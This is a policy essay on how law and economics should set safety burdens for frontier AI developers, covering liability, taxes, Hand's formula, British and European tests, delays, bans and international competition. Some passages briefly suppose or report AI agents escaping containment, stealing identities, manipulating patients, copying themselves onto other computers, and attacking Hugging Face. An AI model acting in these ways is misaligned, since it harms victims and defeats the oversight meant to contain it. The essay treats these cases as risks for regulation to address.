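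This is a real advantage, but the developer still has to estimate the risk before anything goes wrong. Suppose a developer rich enough to pay the full $5 trillion believes that disaster is ten times less likely than it really is. It will choose basic precautions, just as it would if it judged the risk correctly but could pay only a tenth of the harm. People disagree about AI risk, and liability lets the developer choose how much care to take based on its own estimate. After an irreversible disaster, it's too late for a court to correct that estimate.

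In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell found that combining liability and regulation is generally best, because regulators lack knowledge and the threat of a lawsuit is too weak. In our example, strict liability already leads the developer to take basic precautions, so a regulator that always catches violations needs a fine of only about $650 million a year, instead of $1 billion, to make the developer take strong ones.

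### Setting a price or a fixed requirement

In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman asked whether a government that doesn't know companies' costs should set a price and let them respond, or fix the quantity itself. His answer depends on how quickly the benefit of each extra unit of safety falls and how quickly its cost rises. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) restates the rule that a price is better if the marginal benefit falls more slowly than the marginal cost rises, and a quantity is better if it falls faster.

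The advantage of a price over a fixed requirement is σ²(B″ + C″) / 2(C″)², where σ² measures the government's uncertainty about marginal cost, C″ is the positive slope of marginal cost, and B″ is the negative slope of marginal benefit. If marginal benefit falls more steeply than marginal cost rises, the result is negative and a fixed requirement is better.

Suppose agents will escape unless their developer spends at least 60 days testing its containment. The government believes a day of testing costs about $10 million, so it charges developers $10 million for each day they skip. A developer whose real cost is $5 million a day does all the testing, while one whose real cost is $15 million does none and pays $600 million. Ordering the second developer to test for 60 days would cost it $900 million, but its agents would stay contained.

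Suppose instead that each day of testing finds a few minor faults and so prevents about $10 million of damage. The charge works well here, because the second developer is right to skip tests that cost more than they are worth. The order would waste $300 million. Climate change is more like this case, since each extra tonne of greenhouse gas does about as much harm as the last. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, estimated that a price on emissions would bring several times the expected net benefit of a limit on quantity.

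Frontier models probably need fixed requirements where safety has a threshold, such as containment that either holds or fails. But difficulty in measuring harm isn't in itself a reason to prefer a requirement over a tax. If uncertainty about harm is unrelated to uncertainty about costs, it doesn't appear in Weitzman's formula, because a government is as likely to misjudge the harm when it issues an order as when it sets a tax.

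Kaplow and Shavell replied that Weitzman's case for quantities assumes a fixed tax rate. They argued that a tax is better if it rises with the harm or if the government adjusts it after learning more. In the containment example, the government could charge $5 trillion times the chance of escape, and both developers would do the tests. Their argument is right in principle, but the government would have to know that the danger begins below 60 days, and in that case it can just order 60 days. It can't rely on adjusting the tax later if the first escape is irreversible.

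### Proposals for AI

The best-known proposals for AI liability come from the law professor Gabriel Weil. American courts already hold developers liable if they fail to take reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argued that this rule is too weak. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car. Similarly, it might ask whether a developer ran the standard tests, but not whether the developer should have built the model. Weil would apply strict liability, as courts already do to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought this conceivable but noted that courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities.

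A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, SB 358, would apply a narrower rule. Suppose a user asks an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities without the user's knowledge. The victims would have to show that the theft would be a wrong if a human did it, and that neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then have to pay, however careful it had been.

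Weil recognizes that strict liability doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. He would therefore make developers pay punitive damages after near misses, which are smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. One of his examples is a system that manipulates patients into joining a clinical trial. The developer would pay for the patients' injuries and for the risk of catastrophe that the deception revealed.

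If our developer has 100 near misses for every $5 trillion disaster, a court could charge it $50 billion for each near miss. Its expected payments would then equal the expected harm. With ten near misses per disaster, each charge would be $500 billion, the company's entire value, and with fewer than ten the company couldn't pay enough. Weil concedes that punitive damages won't work if near misses are too rare, and says that governments may then need to approve models before release.

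Near misses may also be a misleading guide to the risk of catastrophe. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepted that his scheme could lead companies to eliminate near misses without doing much about catastrophes. A developer might train its agents never to deceive patients but leave them able to copy themselves onto other computers. Weil's answer is to base the damages on the correlation between the two risks. That is sensible, but a court would find the correlation very hard to estimate.

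Weil would also make insurance compulsory and require more of it for models with more dangerous abilities, according to Harvard College (2026). His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) replies to van der Merwe and colleagues, who thought lawsuits should only support regulation. Weil's argument is persuasive for harms that a developer can afford to pay for, such as a billion-dollar fraud, but his opponents are right about the largest harms. They pointed out that a company has no financial reason to avoid damage beyond its total worth, and that courts may take years or even decades to reach a final judgment.

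Anthropic appears to have changed its view on this point. During the debate over California's SB 1047, it told lawmakers that it preferred "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" to enforcement before any harm occurred. Weil objected that nobody can sue after human extinction. By 2026, Anthropic was asking for a law that would let the government block dangerous models, which suggests it did not think lawsuits were enough.

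Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposed making rival developers cover the damages that a developer at fault can't pay. Each would contribute according to its riskiness, which regulators might estimate from computing power, model size and AI revenue. Normally the developer at fault would have to exhaust its own funds first, so it couldn't take risks entirely at its rivals' expense. The others would have a reason to monitor it, and might form a mutual insurance fund that charged careful members less. Because the companies would have to cooperate, Friedman suggested an explicit exemption from competition law.

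This would help victims, but perhaps not enough. Five developers worth $500 billion each could together pay only half of a $5 trillion loss. Even if they acted as one company, spending an extra $800 million on strong precautions for one model would save them only $750 million in expected payments. Friedman's measures of riskiness also have the flaw of a flat tax, since a developer with excellent security might have as much computing power and revenue as one with none. Developers also can't easily monitor each other's security, which each has good commercial reasons to keep secret.

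A "risk tax" on AI appears in "The AI Trilemma", a 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* by Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations. In a June interview, reproduced in the Council's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation*, Mallaby argued that a federal authority should test frontier models before release and block any that would help with a biological weapon or cyberattack. A risk tax would depend on similar tests, because officials can't price the danger if they can't tell whether a model would help to make a weapon.

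Some taxes on AI don't target risk. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, proposed a surcharge on the use of models, chiefly to protect government revenue and living standards as machines replace workers. The surcharge would depend on how much a model is used, not on how dangerous the use is, so a developer would pay more for answering a million questions about cooking than for one about nerve gas. It may be a good way to share the gains from AI, but it wouldn't make any model safer.

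*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models how society should adopt a technology, such as AI, that might cause a disaster and whose risks are learned over time. It finds that adoption should be gradual at first and faster later. If the potential damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason for slower adoption. Companies that don't bear the full damage adopt the technology too quickly, and a policy that treats every sector alike helps but generally isn't enough. This supports keeping a new AI model out of hospitals and power stations for longer than out of video games.

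João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles reached a conclusion close to Shavell's in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, neither compulsory testing nor official approval is enough alone. But if testing is cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome, even when developers can't pay for all the harm. This makes sense, since developers learn about dangers from tests and liability gives them a reason to act on the results. The result is less reassuring for dangers that tests can't detect.

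### Paying for a risk and being forbidden to take it

A risk tax allows a developer to take a risk provided it pays, much as a parking fee allows a driver to use a space. An order to protect the model is more like a rule against blocking a fire exit. Paying the fine doesn't make the violation permissible, so a developer isn't entitled to break the order just because it has budgeted for the fines.

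If Edmundson is right, the state may order a developer to take strong precautions only if the developer already has a duty to take them. A Pigouvian tax doesn't require such a duty. A government can fairly tax petrol to make drivers pay for the pollution they cause, without claiming that they have a duty to stop driving. A tax or strict liability is therefore easier to justify than an order when a precaution goes beyond the developer's clear duties. It also leaves the developer free to find a cheaper way to reduce the risk.

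But payment doesn't make every risk acceptable. A tax goes to the treasury, not to the people in danger, who may not have agreed to the arrangement. Nozick recognised that no payment can make up for some injuries. If a developer could cheaply stop its model from helping to start a pandemic, the state would be wrong to let it pay a tax instead. A tax would also let the richest developers buy the right to take the greatest risks. None of this seems very troubling when a service failure costs customers money, and a tax is usually enough in such cases.

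The state can also combine an order with a charge for the same model. It might order the developer in our example to take strong precautions, because anything less would wrong the people it endangers, and then charge the developer $500 million a year for the remaining risk. If the developer would rather abandon the model than pay, the model may not be worth its danger, though it could still be if much of the benefit goes to people who never pay the developer. In that case, the state might have to lower the charge, but not the level of precaution the developer owes.

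## How large a safety cost may be compelled

Suppose a law makes a developer wait 90 days before releasing a new model, while outside testers check whether the model would help someone build a weapon. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes something similar, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. If the developer loses $10 million in profit for each day it waits and pays the testers $100 million, the law costs it $1 billion.

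Without the tests, the model might help someone carry out an attack that kills a million people in a country of 330 million. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so the attack would do about $10 trillion of harm. The tests would halve the chance of the attack. These numbers are invented, apart from the value of a life, but they help show how widely the main legal standards differ.

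### Weighing the burden against the danger

In January 1944 a barge carrying flour, the *Anna C*, broke loose from a Manhattan pier, drifted against a tanker and sank. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat, but the man in charge of the barge had left the previous afternoon, so nobody noticed the leak. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P times L. Hand thought the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, though he accepted that the attendant could not be expected to stay aboard all the time.

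Because the tests in our example only halve the danger, we should compare their cost with half of the expected harm. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, the tests prevent $5 billion of expected harm for $1 billion, and a developer that skips them is negligent. At a chance of 1 in 5,000, the tests cost as much as the expected harm they prevent.

British law is stricter. Many British employers must reduce risks "as low as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road, the Court of Appeal held that this lets an owner omit a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive tells its inspectors to treat this as a bias in favour of safety. It has no formula for when a disproportion becomes gross, but its guide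 to cost-benefit analysis gives rules of thumb from nuclear regulation. When the risk to the public is low, a precaution can cost up to twice its benefit before the cost is grossly disproportionate. When the risk is high, it can cost up to ten times its benefit.

With a factor of two, the developer has to accept our 90-day wait if the chance of an attack is at least 1 in 10,000. The threshold falls to 1 in 50,000 with a factor of ten.

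British inspectors count the cost of a temporary shutdown, so the developer could include its lost sales. They ignore whether a particular company can afford a precaution, because they want to treat competitors alike, so a developer that was already losing money would have to meet the same standard. The developer also couldn't justify skipping the tests by showing that the whole industry skipped them, since HSE warns that a universal practice may still be a bad one.

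### Significant risks and feasible precautions

American agencies often work under statutes that don't use Hand's comparison. In the Benzene case of 1980, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a rule that would have cut the workplace limit for benzene from ten parts per million to one. The leading opinion held that "safe" does not mean risk-free, so the Secretary of Labor had to find that the existing level posed a significant risk before lowering the limit. For example, it suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-1,000 chance of dying from petrol vapour significant.

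The following year, in the Cotton Dust case, textile companies argued that the benefits of a workplace rule had to bear a reasonable relation to its costs. The Court disagreed because Congress, by telling the agency to protect workers "to the extent feasible", had already decided that their health mattered more than the expense. Cost was a reason to strike down the rule only if the industry couldn't afford to comply.

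The table applies these tests to the 90-day wait.

| Chance of an attack without the tests | Expected harm the tests prevent | Hand's formula | British test | Risk to each resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $50 billion | Required | Required | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 billion | Required | Required | 1 in 330,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | $250 million | Not required | Required with a factor of ten, but not two | 1 in 6.6 million |
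| 1 in 100,000 | $50 million | Not required | Not required | 1 in 33 million |

Every figure in the last column lies between the Court's two examples, so the significant-risk test doesn't give a clear answer in any row. The test suits workers who breathe the same vapour every day better than it suits a small chance of mass death. A 1 in 1,000 chance of the attack means 1,000 deaths on average, but a developer could say that each resident's risk is less than one per cent of what the Court thought significant. Contractualism has the same problem. British inspectors avoid it by also considering how many people one accident might kill, on the grounds that society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each.

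If an agency did find the risk significant, the feasibility test would allow it to impose the wait even in the bottom row, where the cost is 20 times the benefit. That is hard to defend when the same billion dollars could save more lives elsewhere. The test is easier to defend when an agency can't reliably estimate the benefit, as will often be true of frontier models.

Whether an American regulator may ignore costs depends on its statute. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act forbade the Environmental Protection Agency to consider costs when it set national air quality standards. But in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Court held that the agency had to consider costs before deciding that it was "appropriate and necessary" to regulate toxic emissions from power plants. The agency had estimated that the regulation would cost $9.6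 billion a year, and that the direct benefits it could express in dollars were only $4 million to $6 million a year. Congress should therefore state explicitly whether a frontier regulator has to consider costs.

The FRONTIER Act oddly compares a model's total benefits with its catastrophic risk, whereas Hand compared the cost of a single precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and $10 billion in expected harm. Read literally, the bill would let the developer skip a $1 billion test that would halve the harm, because the benefits already exceed the risk. Hand would have called the developer negligent, because the test costs less than the $5 billion in expected harm it would prevent. The bill's sponsors could fix this by also requiring developers to take every precaution whose cost is reasonable for the harm it prevents.

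### Proportionality in Europe

In the European Union, a regulatory burden must be suited to its aim, no heavier than necessary, and not excessive relative to the gain. The Court of Justice set out these requirements in *Fedesa* (1990), when it upheld a ban on giving certain hormones to livestock. It also said it would overturn a legislature's choice in such matters only if the measure was manifestly inappropriate.

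Under the second requirement, a court must consider alternatives. Suppose our developer offers to release the model only to vetted customers for 90 days while the tests continue. This would cost it $300 million instead of $1 billion, and reduce the chance of an attack by 45 per cent instead of 50. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the full wait prevents $500 million more expected harm than the offer, but costs $700 million more. An economist who applied Hand's formula to each extra dollar would accept the offer. British inspectors would normally reject it, because the developer must choose the option that leaves the least risk unless its costs are grossly disproportionate. A European court could uphold either rule. The full wait may still be necessary because the offer protects people slightly less, and paying $700 million to prevent $500 million of expected harm isn't manifestly excessive.

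European judges also allow legislatures to act before the science is settled. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), a European court upheld a ban on adding an antibiotic to animal feed, although scientists still disagreed about the danger to people. It added that regulators can't rely on a purely hypothetical risk. After the break-ins of 2026, a rule on containing agents would easily meet that standard. A rule based only on the possibility that some future model might have the goal of harming us would have more trouble without evidence that models were developing in that direction.

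### What share of income or research spending?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asked a broader question than the courts do. He started from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of a year's national income when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's income per head, to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death.

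In his model, people choose how much to spend each year on reducing a single risk of extinction at the end of a period. If *s* is the share of income they spend, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious guesses of 0.01, 1 per cent and 180, people should spend about 1.8 per cent of their income.

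Jones's main estimate is much higher. He assumes a 1 per cent risk after ten years, half of which no amount of money can remove, and that spending a year's national income would remove half of the rest. On those assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of national income every year for ten years, which would cut the risk to 0.67 per cent. When Jones varied the assumptions at random, optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent, although it was zero in a third of the runs. He gave no weight to future generations.

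The main estimate seems too high on Jones's own figures. Income per head is about $85,000, so giving up 15.8 per cent of it a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. If a life is worth $10 million, reducing the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 per person. The equation appears to count the sacrifice for only one year, although people would make it for ten.

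The argument can still hold after this correction if safety spending works better than Jones assumed. Spending 1 per cent of income for ten years costs $8,500 per person, which is worth paying if it removes about a twelfth of a 1 per cent risk. That seems possible, especially for the first few precautions, but Jones had no data on effectiveness. He used a plausible guess and, as Gilson (2026) reports, doesn't claim to know exactly the right number.

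In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on catastrophic risk, without giving special weight to people in the distant future. They think this matters in a democracy, because an argument from the vast number of future lives would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. That argument would also remove any upper limit on what a state could demand of a developer, because if a disaster would prevent trillions of lives, almost any reduction in the risk would justify almost any cost.

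None of this shows that developers should pay. Jones estimated what a society should spend and suggested taxing the chips used to train AI models as one way to raise the money. As with the levy for government testers, a developer owes the part of this spending that makes its own models safe, and Congress has to justify the rest as a tax.

Some researchers have proposed a minimum share of research budgets instead. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. OpenAI had promised that year to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling systems smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team responsible never received that computing power.

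A legal minimum share would bind rivals in proportion to their size, so complying would put each at less of a disadvantage. But the share wouldn't vary with how dangerous each developer's models are, and a developer could meet much of the requirement by relabelling work it would have done anyway. The requirement might be a reasonable way to fund research that the whole industry needs, but meeting it wouldn't show whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

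Official estimates of the cost of AI laws are much smaller than any of these sums. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that meeting the AI Act's requirements for a typical high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would cost its supplier €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. Those figures are a poor guide to what frontier developers pay, because they covered products such as software that screens job applicants and were made before lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models. They also cover paperwork and checks, whereas the largest cost in our example comes from lost time.

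### The people who would wait for a cure

So far we have counted only the developer's costs. But if the delayed model would have helped to discover a medicine, patients lose too. The British test leaves out their loss because it counts only the sacrifice of the company taking the precaution. In *Michigan v. EPA*, by contrast, the Supreme Court said any disadvantage could count as a cost.

Suppose the model would speed up medical research enough to save 4,000 lives a year, and the 90-day wait postpones all of this by three months. About 1,000 people die who would have lived, a loss of $10 billion. Adding the developer's $1 billion, the chance of an attack now has to be about 1 in 450, instead of 1 in 5,000, before the tests are worth their cost. If researchers can do nine-tenths of the same work with a rival's model, the loss falls to 100 lives and the threshold is 1 in 2,500. (Part of the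 developer's own loss then also turns into its rival's profit, which isn't a loss to society.)

A regulator can easily exaggerate such losses. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get approved by regulators in America and Europe. A three-month delay to a model matters less if the resulting drug would have waited for approval anyway. Amodei is more worried about slow drug approval than about tests of frontier models.

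In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case for counting the losses from delay. The AI he considers would be far more capable than people and might cure most diseases and stop ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

In his simplest model, people alive today can expect another 40 years without superintelligence. If they build it and survive, medicine keeps their annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. Building it immediately increases their life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the highest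 acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

Those figures compare building superintelligence now with never building it. When Bostrom allows people to wait while safety research continues, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk at the start, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after superintelligence. If research halves the risk each year, people should wait about two and a half years when the risk starts at 20 per cent, about seven months when it starts at 5 per cent, and not at all when it starts at 1 per cent.

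Bostrom's formula overstates the harm of short delays. It turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, or about 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. Under the formula, a three-month delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by about 0.6 percentage points, but with the actual death rate a reduction of about 0.2 points is enough. So even on his assumptions, a 90-day test of a system that might kill everyone could easily be justified.

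Bostrom would probably not object to such a test. He thinks research will reduce the risk fastest just after a dangerous system exists, when people can study it, so he recommends moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before full deployment. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he considers only the interests of people alive now. When he posted the paper on a forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and said that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall.

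The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that he finds arguments for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances, and that at 58, his chance of living to 65 depends on the race towards superintelligence. His reply points to a weakness in the comparison with surgery. A patient can refuse an operation, but a company that launches a system that might kill everyone makes the choice for people who would rather risk dying of old age. Bostrom himself observes that the young and healthy should generally prefer a later launch date than the old and sick.

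Bostrom's argument also weakens if medicine can advance without superintelligence. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), which extends an earlier model by Jones, shows that allowing for economic growth without advanced AI weakens the case for accepting high risks. Bostrom himself thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that other research would soon slow ageing by 90 per cent.

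Some of Bostrom's readers have argued about whether a government that enforces a delay harms the people who die waiting. On one view, it does, just as someone who stops a surgeon at gunpoint harms the patient. On the other, the disease kills these people, and nobody has a right to the discoveries a scientist might have made, so a government that forces a scientist to retire wrongs him but not his potential patients.

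The state is more like a hospital that closes an operating theatre because its gas supply might explode and kill people in the next ward. The comparison with the gunman leaves out why the state intervenes. A patient may die because of the closure, and the hospital should admit this, but he had no right to an operation that put others in such danger. If the gas supply was safe and the hospital hadn't bothered to check, he would have a serious complaint. So officials who impose a delay have to count the deaths it may cause and end it as soon as it stops making people much safer, whichever side is right about what "harm" means.

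### Bans and pauses without an end

Each extension of a delay usually adds less safety than the one before. In our example, suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, and each further 90 days of testing prevents a tenth as much harm as the previous 90. The first period prevents $5 billion of expected harm, the second $500 million and the third $50 million, while the developer loses at least $900 million each time. Hand's formula supports only the first period. The British test might support a second, but not a third. An indefinite pause would therefore fail all these comparisons unless the danger remained very high or researchers kept finding better ways to reduce it.

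The British test doesn't really support a ban, which is the extreme case. HSE says that inspectors can't reject a design if that would stop a business that has no other way to achieve its essential purpose. They can only insist that the design be as safe as is reasonably practicable. Hand's formula has no such exception, so if a technology would almost certainly kill everyone, giving it up is a reasonable precaution, however profitable it might have been.

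Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right, the risk might exceed even Bostrom's 97 per cent threshold. They therefore disagree with him mainly about the probability of disaster, though someone who cares about future generations would also set a much lower threshold than he does.

Bostrom worries that a temporary moratorium could become permanent without anyone choosing that. Officials might put off each new launch date, like a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. A moratorium might also end badly if computers and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, because developers could make a sudden leap when it was lifted. He finds it more attractive for a developer with a clear lead to pause by itself, since that pause ends when a rival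 catches up. That limit may be less reassuring if the rival is careless.

Congress could reduce the danger of a pause becoming permanent by making it expire unless officials find new evidence, as the FRONTIER Act does with its 90-day orders. Or it could forbid a dangerous kind of system until a developer meets a stated safety standard. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that the standard would be hard to specify precisely.

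If Congress is deadlocked, an expiring ban lapses even if the danger remains, while a conditional ban stays in force even if the danger has gone. Letting the ban lapse seems better for a system that might help criminals steal money, but letting it continue may be better for one that might kill everyone, provided that the evidence for the danger is good and somebody with authority has to keep reviewing it.

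The permanent ban in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply even to systems that their developers could show were safe. This is hard to justify on the evidence of 2026, because Congress could achieve much the same protection with a conditional ban and keep the possible benefits. A supporter could reply that companies would put enormous pressure on any agency that could approve these systems. This is a fair worry, but the same companies could press Congress to repeal the permanent ban.

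Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, would require much less of developers than any of these proposals. They argue that governments should avoid moratoriums for now and build their ability to regulate, through reporting rules, whistleblower protection and facilities for testing models. They say these measures would impose only negligible burdens on developers, because taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Their advice makes sense where nobody yet knows what to require. But even Hand's barge owner had to pay someone to stay aboard, so "negligible" is too low a limit for a developer whose model has already been shown to be dangerous.

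### Compensation and compelled disclosure

The American constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Our 90-day wait would probably survive a developer's claim that it takes the model for as long as the delay lasts. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium on building beside Lake Tahoe wasn't automatically a taking. Courts have to consider how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and what kind of action the government took. The developer's claim would be weaker because frontier developers have been expecting regulation for years and some have asked for it.

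A permanent ban is a harder case. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a state must normally compensate a landowner if a regulation makes the land worthless, unless the law already forbade the intended use. But the Court suggested that owners of commercial goods ought to know that a new regulation might make their goods worthless. So the Constitution may allow Congress to ban a model without compensating its owner.

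Laws that make developers reveal information raise two other problems. One is that trade secrets can be property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that publishing a pesticide maker's data could count as taking its property if the government had promised to keep the data secret, but not if the company had submitted the data knowing that the government might disclose it. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by saying in advance what the government will publish.

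Freedom of speech also limits what a state may compel. Courts are more willing to let a state require companies to disclose plain facts about a product than to give opinions on a controversial subject. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a different law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the law took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak.

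The second argument applies more strongly to a published safety framework than to a test result, because the developer has to state in the framework how much risk it finds acceptable. A requirement to let outside testers examine a model and report confidentially to a regulator should be easier to defend. It reveals less to competitors, and the testers, rather than the developer, give an opinion on whether the model is safe.

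## When a state can bind only some of the competitors

Congress can stop OpenAI and Anthropic from racing each other, but a developer in Beijing could still take their customers. An American official may therefore repeat the developers' excuse at the national level and say that the United States can't be expected to burden its companies while China leaves its own alone. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to this in November, when he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

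### Does the answer to developers also answer governments?

If a developer won't wait unless its rivals do, a government can make them all wait. Nobody can make all governments wait, so a government whose rivals won't hold back has a better excuse than a developer has. It may also have more to lose, because a company that falls behind loses money, while a country might lose its independence to a rival with far stronger AI. In a 2026 essay on restraining AI development, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says that democracies might cede power to authoritarian states by slowing down. He thinks people worried about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this.

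But governments can make agreements with each other that developers may not be allowed to make. The United States and China are free to sign a treaty on a pause, for example, even if competition law forbids Anthropic and Google to agree on one. A government that uses the lack of an agreement as its excuse should therefore be able to show that it tried to get one.

Carlsmith doubts that two countries racing to build superintelligence must be in a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. You have a strong reason to rush if you expect the rival to, but if you expect it to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk. If extinction is worth nothing, you should then rush only if you value a world that neither country dominates at less than about 56 per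 cent of a world that your country leads. Otherwise the two countries are in an assurance game, and a government may cause a race by assuming that its rival will race.

Carlsmith adds that this reasoning fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because it will rush whatever the other does. That government could be the United States as well as China. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump called the technology "almost completely good" and said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A Chinese official could reasonably cite that speech as a reason not to slow down. A government that rejects international limits on principle can't use their absence as an excuse, just as a developer that lobbies against a law can't excuse itself by saying no law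 exists.

### Precautions that work without foreign help

Many safety measures work regardless of what other countries do. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, better containment at OpenAI would have protected Hugging Face even if every Chinese laboratory had been careless. A state can require containment without a treaty because the rule protects its own residents from its own companies.

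A state can also reduce the risk of theft without foreign help, though not by as much as a worldwide rule would. In the earlier example, five developers had equally capable models, and poor security gave thieves a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one. Suppose that three are American and two are abroad. A US law that makes the three secure their models reduces the chance to about 40 per cent. That is nearly half the reduction from a worldwide rule, which would lower the chance to 10 per cent if all five complied.

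If the two foreign developers publish their weights, thieves don't need to steal anything, so protecting an equally capable American model achieves very little. But if the American model is better, security keeps thieves from getting its extra abilities. It also preserves the lead Bessent wants, so he has little basis for objecting that security helps China.

### How far behind are the rivals?

The value of an American delay depends on how soon someone else could supply a similar model. The best evidence concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and whose safeguards users can remove. Chinese companies make most of the leading ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, compares them with the best closed models on hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about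 as well on 70 short tasks as the best models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index of ability, found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months, so the gap has not been shrinking on this broader measure.

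Other evidence suggests that the gap is larger. According to *How far behind are open models*, public tests may understate it by almost a factor of two. If that is true of Epoch's index, the gap is closer to eight months than four. A later test by the British institute and its American counterpart found Kimi K3, another Chinese model, well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, though ahead of GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may explain the lag.

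Suppose Congress delays the public release of a model for 90 days while hospitals use it to find and fix weaknesses in their software. If foreign rivals are at least four months from releasing a downloadable model of similar ability, they can't defeat the purpose of the delay. A year-long delay would be less effective, because criminals could probably use the foreign model for most of the second half. Foreign competition therefore limits how long a delay stays useful.

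Foreign competition limits a general slowdown more severely. If foreign developers are four months behind and keep their present pace, an American slowdown can delay the world's first model with a given dangerous ability by at most four months. If each wait under Amodei's proposed speed limit delayed the next American model by its full length, two 60-day waits would use up the whole lead. An American slowdown could achieve more if foreign developers depend on copying American models, since they would then slow down too, but it would be reckless to rely on that without better evidence.

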